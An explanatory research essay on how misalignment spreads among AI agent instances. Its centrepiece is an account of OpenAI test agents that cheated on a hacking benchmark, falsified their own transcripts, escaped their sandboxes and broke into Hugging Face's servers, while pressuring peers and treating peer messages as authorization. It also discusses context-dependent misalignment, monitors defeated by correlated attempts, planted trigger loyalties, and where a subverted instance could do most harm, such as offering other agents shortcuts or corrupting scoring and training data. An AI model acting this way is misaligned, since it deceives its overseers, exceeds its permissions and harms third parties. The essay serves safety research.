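Cheating spread to most of a team after a single example, but on half of the models tested, no agents adopted AI supremacy, even with instructions selected for persuasiveness. A likely explanation is that cheating helped each agent do the task it already had, which was to submit a program that passed. To adopt AI supremacy, an agent had to abandon its task for something its developer had probably trained it to refuse.

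No experiment has tested this directly, so it is an inference from studies that used different models and measured different things. Three findings support it. Cheats persisted most on hard tasks, where agents had few honest ways to pass. The instruction to delete a user's files spread when it described the deletion as ordinary tidying. Busy agents did not readily pass on ideas unrelated to their work.

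This explanation doesn't account for concern for whales, which spread widely without helping with the programming task. Harmfulness must matter separately, perhaps because models aren't trained against caring about whales. The channel may matter too, because a cheat appeared in the shared record automatically, whereas each convert to an ideology had to decide to send a message. A better experiment would spread harmful and harmless ideas through the same channel and vary whether each one helped with the task.

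If the inference is right, a subverted instance would do better to offer other agents a shortcut than to try to persuade them to adopt its goal. They would copy the shortcut without sharing the goal, and that might be enough. For example, an instance trying to keep a flawed security check from being fixed would only need the other agents to get into the habit of working around it.

When cheating spreads easily, it also matters less who starts it. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating on its own, and the agents act independently, at least one member of a team of 16 will cheat about 69% of the time. In a team of 64, it is almost certain. The cheating may then spread as far as it would have with a saboteur. So the total harm can be large even though any one subverted instance has little influence. Its influence would be greater where agents rarely come up with the cheat themselves, or where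 it can choose which of several cheats the others see first.

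## How much did single agents matter when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. No person told them to do it, and OpenAI, which ran them, had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents left a nearly complete record of their messages to each other, so we can examine how much single agents steered the group.

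Most of what outsiders know about single agents' roles in the attack comes from three investigators who worked inside OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced who started the agents' projects, who joined and who objected. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI control.

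### What happened

On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use an assigned flaw to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the assigned flaw doesn't give enough access.

Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found a shared internal server where they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within an hour, one of them proposed a way to work out the hidden text for any task without doing the task, and another later confirmed that it worked.

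They could have stopped there, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the text. But the agents had read the published description of the test and believed the scorer would also examine how they got the answer, so they spent the following days trying to disguise how they got it. Some worked on altering the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain falsified entries. The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small trials.

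This effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. They escaped their test environments onto the internet, found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed, and broke into the company's servers on July 11. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later.

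About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How reliable the record is

The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They had the contents of the message board and transcripts from agents that, by their estimate, produced well over 95% of its activity. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

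These AI readers made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was, which would make the leading agents look more important than they were. The researchers also could not rule out that the readers had lied to them.

OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigation also did not cover how the behavior arose in training. These gaps are serious because training may have given all the agents the same tendencies, which is the main alternative to the explanation that some agents led the others.

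The evaluation also ran without safeguards that OpenAI uses elsewhere. OpenAI says its automated monitors, which read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, were not running. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software used with its public products could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore evidence about unsupervised agents, and a supervised organization running on the same model might have behaved very differently.

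### The founder and the coordinator

One agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, founded the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed signs of other agents on the server, and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In its reasoning, the founder wrongly inferred that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, and apparently didn't see that it had prompted them.

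The founder also helped turn the group's attention toward Hugging Face. On July 9 it came across a restricted dataset there and asked whether anyone had credentials. An agent called 38148c took up the search the next day and quickly found some.

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. This successor became the board's main coordinator. It reasoned that it should delegate, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work.

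Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Still, the sample suggests that one agent's requests reached a substantial part of the group.

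An agent that received an assignment might have done the same thing without it. The best evidence that the coordinator changed an outcome comes from a project to learn how the scorer worked. Agent 49903 had proposed that agents about to finish arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after they submitted. Several tried it on July 9, with modest results, and then interest faded. The coordinator read the early reports, put new agents in charge and told them to recruit volunteers. On July 11 one volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen others, revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

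Its backing did not guarantee success. It also appointed an agent to study why the test environments sometimes restarted. Many agents hoped to exploit these restarts, but the appointed agent tried many approaches and made little progress.

The coordinator organized the most work overall, but other agents, including one called JAN183411, directed most of the break-in at Hugging Face, the worst thing the group did. Finding credentials does not seem to have been a priority for the coordinator. It did ask some agents to look for a link between Hugging Face and the practice programs, but they found none, and it seems to have lost interest.

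### Pressure to take risks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's chance of completing its own task. The coordinator often had a long-running agent recruit others for these experiments, preferably agents with little budget left. Recruiters argued that the volunteers had nothing to lose. Many agents had already seen their task's hidden text by illegitimate means and called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to fail them for it.

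One such agent promised to take part, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. A recruiter replied that the result would "save hundreds" and asked it to honor its commitment. In its reasoning, the agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value to the others. It decided to take part, though the investigators did not confirm that it did.

Another agent still had a very large budget when its peers urged it to sacrifice its run at once. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An earlier volunteer accepted a risky experiment and never posted again. Its transcript ends just afterward, and other agents then told everyone not to repeat the test.

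The recruiters' argument was false. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so a "poisoned" agent could have passed by submitting the text it already had. As far as the transcripts show, the recruiters believed their argument. This resembles the experiments in which an honest but misinformed agent misled its group, except that here nearly everyone had the same wrong information and nobody could correct it.

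Pressure did not always work. Agent 49903, which had invented the scorer project, prepared a riskier version of its own experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting. It had calculated that the likely benefit was too small to justify the risk to its task.

### Why agents joined, and which ones refused

An AI reader examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour and recorded every motive it found:

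| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Restarting its practice program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

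The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, three quarters of the agents joined without giving an assignment as a reason. Most seem to have found something on the board that looked useful for the problem they already had. This fits the contagion experiments, in which a cheat spread easily when it helped agents with their own work.

Many of the agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that it was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that stopped because it had no authority to interfere with a real company's systems. A peer then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead, although the peer had no more authority than it did.

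A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found one that recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to join. OpenAI quotes two more that withdrew, and says some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

An agent that walked away avoided doing harm itself, but it also stopped influencing the others. An agent that objected within the group's own rules could have a larger effect. One member of the group asked for consent to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked system and request access. Another agent, apparently the same 38148c that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The first agent dropped the idea. One objection was enough to prevent this step, even though both agents were probably taking part in the wider attack.

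Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that agents mostly obeyed such vetoes and requests to pause. But the rules were easy to abuse. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as permission. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work.

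No agent warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some raised it on the message board instead, as though the group were the proper authority. An organization that relies on its AI agents to report misconduct would need to give them an obvious way to do it, though nobody knows whether these agents would have used one.

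### What happened when the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process ended them. An AI reader had ranked eleven agents, including JAN183411, as the attack's most important coordinators, and all eleven were gone by early that day. Activity on the board fell sharply, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down over the next day and a half.

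This doesn't prove that the group depended on its coordinators, because hundreds of ordinary agents stopped too, and the attack had so far turned up little about the scorer. A fairer test would have stopped only the coordinators, or stopped an equal number of ordinary agents and left the coordinators running.

There are signs that the remaining agents could fill the gaps. By July 13, another agent had become an important coordinator, mainly in a renewed effort to take over OpenAI's internal server. It seems to have promoted a system of signed messages so that agents could prove who was giving an order, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. (At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.)

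Before the mass stoppage, a small team had already replaced a missing member without outside help. The agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and put up its own copy when no one vetoed the plan. When the missing agent came back, it thanked the teammate and left it in charge.

Some of the agents' work remained usable after they had gone. According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material left behind on the server and used it to regain administrator access. They didn't need the earlier agents to contact or persuade them.

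### Would another agent have taken the role?

Nobody can rerun the week of July 7 with a different agent in the founder's place, but several events come close.

Agents would almost certainly have had a message board without the founder. A different board had already been running for about five hours when the founder started its own, and the founder didn't know about it. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the same internal server since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on June 27 led staff to agents using such a board, but the on-call team let the evaluation continue. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, which erased the messages. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the agents built a new board in a different way about a day after the evaluations resumed.

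This is unsurprising given the number of agents alone. If only one agent in 1,000 would start a board unprompted, a run of 20,000 agents would include about 20 that would, and removing any one of them would change very little.

Many of the group's inventions also had more than one inventor. Two agents separately came up with personal mailboxes. At least three agents seem to have found a way to falsify records before the agent whose method caught on. They may have had less impact because they did not share ready-to-use code with instructions. An agent's influence may have depended more on making an idea easy for others to copy than on having it first.

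Hugging Face was a likely target even without the founder's request. In May, an agent on an unrelated task had used an exposed credential to search the site for a missing file. OpenAI also reports that on July 8, the day before the founder asked for credentials, agents were already trying to fetch task-related material from the site.

All this points to a tendency the agents shared. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and believes the collaboration training led to the unauthorized messaging. In rare cases, training then rewarded the messaging itself. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the same training might explain why agents treated requests from strangers as instructions, but testing this was outside the investigation's scope.

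The tasks gave the agents a common motive. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others. Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were also more likely to take part.

The speed with which agents joined the attack is further evidence, though limited. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined. But these agents had already chosen to take part in a forum devoted largely to cheating. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so the model's tendencies did not lead every instance into the attack.

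The timing also shows that a shared tendency was not enough by itself. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when 38148c found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, early on July 11. Hundreds switched from other projects after another agent confirmed the method and posted it. Most were apparently willing to attack but did not until another agent showed them how.

Single agents may therefore have mattered most to the timing. JAN183411 gained deeper control of the servers at about 16:00 on July 11, less than ten hours before so many agents stopped running. OpenAI reports that an agent had already confirmed that the method would work but had not used it to run a command, so if JAN183411 had not taken the final step, another agent might well have. But if that had happened half a day later, most of the agents that went on to spread through Hugging Face's systems would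 already have stopped running, and the attack might have been much smaller.

The coordinator's importance is harder to judge. Even at its peak, it sent only about a fifth of the assignments, and other agents led the attack itself. Another agent would surely have organized the work in its absence, yet the scorer project had stalled for lack of an organizer until the coordinator took it up. Removing the coordinator would probably have changed which projects succeeded, but not whether the group tried to cheat or attacked Hugging Face.

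Nobody appointed the coordinator, which began with little more than a large budget, a predecessor's notes and a readiness to hand out work. A subverted instance with the same advantages might have taken that position and reached perhaps a third of the group. It is much less certain whether the others would have followed it toward a goal of its own, since the coordinator was mostly asking them to help with something they already wanted. The attack also doesn't show what one subverted instance could do among aligned colleagues, because so many of these agents were already willing to cheat.

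## Does one bad instance matter if every instance runs the same model?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been willing to cheat before any other agent wrote to them. This suggests an objection to studying single bad instances. Copies of a model share their weights, so every copy has the same flaws. If only one instance has behaved badly, the others may just not have met the situation that brings the flaw out.

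The comparison with human staff makes the objection stronger. An employer who dismisses one thief among 100 employees can still trust most of the others, but if one of 100 copies steals, the other 99 would probably do the same in its situation. The remedy, whether retraining, a new standing instruction or tighter permissions, therefore has to apply to all 100. Copies are also less useful than human colleagues as checks on each other. A company hires an outside auditor partly because the auditor's interests differ from the bookkeeper's, but two copies of one model may have the same interests.

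The objection even applies to the definition of influence, which compares a subverted instance with a sound one in the same role. Suppose a flaw makes every copy of a model approve 60% of a certain kind of dangerous code change. Replacing one reviewer with another copy leaves the rate at 60%, so each reviewer's influence is zero even though the organization is at serious risk.

### Same weights, different contexts

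One bad instance can matter because many failures depend on context. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Training or testing would probably expose the pervasive kind. If a fault is context-dependent, one instance can become misaligned while its copies do not.

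Some Claude models have failed in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which they broke into real organizations' systems during tests of hacking skill. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

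The failures were very rare. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and they involved only six of those runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned"* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. Anthropic later screened roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe. (The reader and the agents came from the same family of models, so a blind spot common to both could have hidden some cases.)

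These incidents support both sides. The same weights behaved acceptably in nearly all the other runs, so context clearly mattered. But every copy was presumably ready to attack a real system on the basis of a mistaken instruction. The weights determine which contexts can make a copy misbehave, and a particular copy may encounter one by chance or because an attacker arranged it.

A single instance can therefore matter by passing a rare context on to other instances. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 instances, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of encountering a context that makes it misaligned. If nothing spreads, about one instance becomes misaligned every ten days. Now suppose that instance posts what it read to a forum that all the others use, and half of them become misaligned too. One encounter has then produced about 500 misaligned instances. The others would have stayed aligned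 if the first instance had not encountered the context, so its influence was large even though it has the same weights as they do. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how shared weights can increase one instance's influence, because a context that makes one instance misaligned has a good chance of doing the same to its copies.

There is some evidence that a model will continue misconduct it would not have started. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model did not start sabotage when given ordinary research tasks. When AISI gave it a history of reasoning and actions already heading toward sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of earlier models, though that rate could still be low, and it often tried to disguise this. The test resembles an agent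 taking over half-finished work more than one listening to a colleague's argument, so it is better evidence about memory files and handovers than about persuasion.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this kind of spread is the most plausible way for a model's copies to become consistently hostile in the near future. A model that acquired a hostile goal in training would have to hide it through nearly every test, but a model that adopts one only in rare situations has nothing to hide beforehand. For example, it might consider seizing resources only after someone has given it an ambitious real-world task and the access needed to carry it out. An instance with a long-term goal would then have a reason to recruit others to help it succeed. Redwood Research still considers this quite unlikely with current models, because they are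 unreliable, bad at hiding what they do and weak at long-term planning.

### Two routes to a sudden turn

In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds AI research, published Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which describes two ways that many instances could fail together. Misaligned ideas or behaviors can pass from agent to agent, as in the contagion experiments. They can also come from an environment that many agents share, such as a laboratory's common code repository or a popular website. If something in that environment makes one agent misaligned, every other agent that reads it is at risk at the same time.

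The two routes would look very different to an observer. If the number of turned agents doubled every hour, it would take about 13 hours to spread from one agent to all 5,000 in an organization, and the agents would leave messages along the way. If all 5,000 loaded the same file at the start of an hourly session, they would all be exposed to the problem within an hour, without needing to message each other.

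A subverted instance may have written the file that causes the problem on the environmental route, even though this route seems to favor the objection because it needs no persuader. The result would look like a fault in the model until someone checked who had edited the file.

Anderson's evidence comes from the Hugging Face incident and from AISI's tests of Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. In those tests, instances in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. He argues that such cases show context-dependent goals are more dangerous than people had assumed, because when one instance becomes misaligned, others are likely to follow. He acknowledges that it is unclear how strongly misalignment spreads, since OpenAI's agents were already looking for ways to cheat and may have been unusually easy to influence.

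A company may argue that its model is safe because it has no coherent hostile goal that it pursues across all contexts. That argument does not rule out many copies suddenly turning hostile, since they would only need to pick up a goal on the spot. Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than a coordinated plot among instances that were hostile from the start, but he thinks laboratories and outside evaluators still underestimate them.

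### Why Anthropic rates the risk as low

Anthropic's report assesses eight pathways by which misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm, including sabotage of safety research, hidden weaknesses in code and poisoned training data for later models. It covers models in use as of July 15, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

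Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe pervasive misalignment that it has missed. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it is less confident of this. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, attributes this claim partly to Anthropic's view that its current models can't yet get right the many steps needed to cause a catastrophe without anyone noticing.

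Anthropic also expects to stop most attempts in time. According to the commentary, Anthropic's argument about reversible harm inside the company is that a model that wanted to cause harm would probably try many times, monitors could see many of those attempts and would catch at least one, and staff would then fix the problem.

Repeated attempts make detection much more likely if each has an independent chance of being caught. If monitors have only a 5% chance of catching any one attempt, they would catch at least one of 60 about 95% of the time. But a group failure could weaken this protection in two ways. If all 60 attempts happen within minutes, the alarm may come too late for anyone to act on it. And if the monitor overlooks this type of attempt because it shares the agents' blind spot, 60 attempts may be hardly more likely to be detected than one.

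Anderson finds Anthropic's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable. His main disagreement is that he thinks it underestimates very widespread, correlated failures in the places where they would do most harm. He also expects many of its arguments to fail as models become more capable and laboratories train them to work in groups. Anthropic concedes part of this, since its list of limitations includes the possibility that some forms of context-dependent misalignment are harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

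Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the context that makes a model misaligned could simply be one where it is confident that nobody is testing it, or where it could gain a great deal. Such contexts may be rare in testing but common in real work, so calling misalignment "context-dependent" doesn't make it less dangerous. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice in time, because it discovered its agents' break-ins only after the events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

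Anthropic's earlier report on Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes a section on what limits the spread of context-dependent misalignment. Redwood Research largely agreed with that section but objected that Anthropic's overall assessment never referred to it. It also pointed out that the main reason for reassurance, the model's poor planning and stealth, will probably not last long.

Outside review has so far added little independent evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

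The low rating seems defensible for the models it covers, mostly because causing a catastrophe would require so much skill. The argument from monitoring is weaker, because monitoring works best against scattered attempts by individual instances and worst when many instances misbehave at once.

### Four cases

Whether one bad instance matters depends on where the fault lies, and an organization might face any of the four cases below. A planted loyalty means someone has deliberately trained a model to secretly serve a particular person or group.

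| Where the fault lies | What persuasion adds | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| One subverted instance | Potentially most of the harm, because sound colleagues would otherwise limit it to its own permissions | Fresh copies behave well in the same role |
| One shared file or prompt | Little among agents that read it, but they may win over agents that didn't | Readers misbehave, other copies don't, and removing the file protects new sessions |
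| One flawed model | Little among copies, but it may help them win over people or agents on other models | Fresh copies with clean contexts show the same fault on the same tasks |
| One model with a planted loyalty | Little once every copy has met the trigger, but before that one instance can pass the trigger to the others | Tests that happen to include the trigger, or records of who changed the training data |

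An operator who catches one instance misbehaving could distinguish most of these cases by experiment. The operator could give 100 fresh copies the same task without the instance's memory, messages or shared files. If nearly all of them misbehave, the fault is probably in the model. If they behave well, the operator could restore one piece of the context at a time until the misconduct returns, then give the full context to a different model to learn whether it makes other models misbehave too. The copies may, however, recognize the test and behave well for that reason.

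The right remedy also depends on where the fault is. Restarting a subverted instance may be enough if it has left nothing behind, and a bad file needs to be deleted. The operator has to change or withdraw the model itself only if the fault is in the weights, so the objection about dismissing one employee in a hundred is strongest in that case.

A planted loyalty is the hardest to expose because ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. Qureshi, summarizing work by the AI researcher Owain Evans, explains that a model can pass standard safety tests and still have a trigger that the testers don't know to try. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 Anthropic study titled *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. But catching an overt saboteur doesn't show that an audit would find one that waits for a signal.

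Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. According to the commentary, it argues that a capable hidden loyalty would be hard to insert undetected, and that few people have a self-interested reason to build one that causes a catastrophe. The first argument has some force, but the second fits poorly with insiders such as Ana Montes, who spied out of political conviction. Someone might also plant a loyalty only to gain control, without intending the catastrophe that followed.

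### Does mixing models help?

The obvious remedy for a shared flaw is to use different models. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. He says that using a different model is already usual, but using one from a different family is not. A different model is less likely to have the same blind spot, and it may react differently to the same bad example. In Vaid's experiments on copied cheating, nearly all GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied an accepted cheat, but the cheat had no such effect on Claude Opus 5.5.

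Using models from different families may also be safer when one model writes training data for another. Qureshi describes an experiment in which a model taught to prefer owls produced apparently meaningless sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model.

But a monitor that notices a problem is useful only if it sticks to its judgment when the other agents disagree. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured how often one model defers to another. They used seven open-weight models from four companies and 238,682 short texts. The models had to decide whether a statement was sarcastic, decide whether it was positive or negative, or answer a yes-or-no common-sense question.

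Each test had two rounds. In the first, two agents separately labeled the same text and explained their choices. If they disagreed, one of them, the judge, saw both labels and explanations in the second round and decided again. The researchers repeated each round ten times because a model's answer may vary between tries. They then calculated how much the other agent's answer shifted the judge's probability of choosing that agent's label. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the judge always switched. For example, a judge that never called a text sarcastic on its own but did so in seven of ten tries after reading the other agent's answer would score 0.7 on that text.

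In most pairings the score was above 0.5, although no agent was told to persuade anyone. A judge's consistency when working alone was a poor predictor of how hard it was to sway. Gemma 27B gave the same label all ten times for 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the easiest model to sway, with an average score of 0.89. GPT-OSS 20B gave mixed labels for 58% of those texts and was the hardest to sway, at 0.28. Scores varied more with the judging model than with the model it was hearing from.

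Mixing models did not reliably make agents more resistant. GPT-OSS 20B was between 17% and 79% less susceptible to other models than to its own copies, depending on the task, while Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more susceptible to other models. A difference in the texts complicates these comparisons. Two copies of one model can disagree only about texts on which that model's answers vary, so the same-model scores come entirely from such texts. The mixed pairs also included texts on which the judge had always given the same answer.

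The same limitation also shows an advantage of mixing models. Copies of Gemma 27B would almost never disagree about sarcasm, so if the model misread a text, a second copy would usually confirm the mistake. A different model disagrees more often. The judges' final labels were also more accurate in mixed pairs than in same-model pairs. But that benefit came from honest peers, and a subverted peer would have just as many disagreements to exploit.

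A subverted instance might not need to run on a large model to persuade other instances. When Laustsen and colleagues paired large and small models from the same family, the small Gemma and Llama models were about as persuasive as the large ones, or more so, though small Qwen models had much less effect on large ones. An organization therefore can't assume that its most capable model will resist persuasion by weaker ones.

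Qwen 72B's susceptibility to Llama 70B was only 0.13 when Qwen could see its own earlier answer, but rose to 0.76 when the researchers removed that answer. Llama's susceptibility to Qwen was 0.53 either way. An easy precaution is to have each reviewer record its own judgment before reading anyone else's and keep that judgment in view, though these results suggest this may help some models a great deal and others not at all.

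The study covers a single exchange about a choice between two options, and it used compressed models that are smaller and older than those leading laboratories use, so its numbers shouldn't be applied directly to a team of current agents. The broader warning is more likely to hold, because the researchers could not predict how a pair would behave from either model's performance alone.

That warning also makes mixing models harder. Four models give 16 combinations of judge and peer, including those where both are the same model, and ten models give 100. A combination that is stable on easy tasks may not be stable on hard ones, so an organization would have to test each type of work separately and repeat the tests whenever it replaced a model. It would also have to give some roles to a model that isn't its best, and perhaps show confidential work to a competitor's system.

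Each added model might also be flawed. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of a planted loyalty. With three models, the chance that all of them have one is less than 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does rises to almost 6%. Using different models therefore reduces the risk if all three must agree before anything happens, but increases it if any of them can act alone.

Independence is an optimistic assumption, because companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's agents each coordinated through channels that nobody meant them to use. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents for teamwork in much the same way as OpenAI does.

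A laboratory could avoid much of the expense by using one model for most of its work and a model from another family only for the monitors. It would then have far fewer combinations to test, though it would still need to know how often those monitors drop an objection after reading an agent's explanation.

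## Where in an automated research pipeline would one instance have the most influence?

In an automated research pipeline, some instances choose questions, others run experiments or score the results, and eventually the laboratory uses the findings to train a new model. A subverted instance can do its job badly at any stage, but it does far more damage where many other instances build on its work and nobody repeats that work.

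The most influential positions are probably those that control how the laboratory scores results and what data it uses to train the next model. An agent that runs one experiment among hundreds usually has much less influence.

### Who relies on each stage

Nobody has measured how long errors survive at each stage of such a pipeline, so the last column of this table is an inference from how the stages fit together.

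| Stage | Who relies on the output | How long an error is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Every agent assigned to the project | Until the project ends, or longer if nobody returns to the neglected questions |
| Running experiments | Agents that extend the result or reuse its code | Until another agent repeats the experiment or fails to build on it |
| Preparing data | Every experiment that uses the dataset | As long as the dataset stays in use |
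| Scoring results | Everyone who compares methods | Until someone checks the scores against a separate measure |
| Writing up | Managers, and agents that read the report instead of the original records | Until a reader goes back to the records |
| Training the next model | Every user and every instance of that model | As long as the model runs, or longer if it helps to train its successor |

A bad choice of question is especially hard to notice, because it leads to missing results rather than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues' five automated researchers began with a survey of earlier methods that four other agents had written. When their task was to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, 98% of the methods they proposed followed an approach that Wei and colleagues had published in 2023. An instance that wrote such a survey might influence all five researchers at once.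 But they didn't have to follow the survey, and on two other faults they switched to a different type of training once it scored better.

An invented example shows how much the number of dependents can matter:

later work at risk = share of later work that depends on the output × chance that an error survives checks

Suppose 0.5% of later work depends on one experimenter, and an error in its results has a 10% chance of surviving the laboratory's checks. Such an error would affect an average of 0.05% of later work, or 5 out of 10,000 results. All later work depends on the scorer, so even if its errors have only a 5% chance of surviving, one would affect an average of 500 out of 10,000 results, a hundred times as many.

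The scorer's risk is more uneven than the average suggests. The checks usually catch a scoring error before the laboratory loses much, but one time in 20 they miss it, and all 10,000 results rest on faulty scores. To reduce the scorer's risk to the experimenter's level, the checks could miss only one scoring error in 2,000.

These figures also include some risk that honest mistakes would create anyway. If a sound scorer would make a similar error one time in five, it would put 1% of later work at risk on average, so the subverted scorer's influence would be 4 percentage points rather than 5.

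The comparison changes if the fault is in the model rather than in one instance. A laboratory with 20 such experimenters, each supporting a different 0.5% of later work, would have 10% of that work at risk if they all made the same kind of error. That is twice the scorer's share, although each experimenter has very little influence.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Existing pipelines cover only some of these stages. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to teach it. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI more capable than themselves. Each agent worked in an isolated environment but posted its findings to a shared forum and uploaded its code for the others to use. To get a score, it sent its predictions to a separate server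 that held the correct answers.

The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

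The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked for a combined 800 hours and could submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. Tests on other kinds of task are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

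Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's own judgments well enough. A result from a small experiment didn't automatically carry over to a commercial model, and a false result from a subverted experimenter would face the same obstacle.

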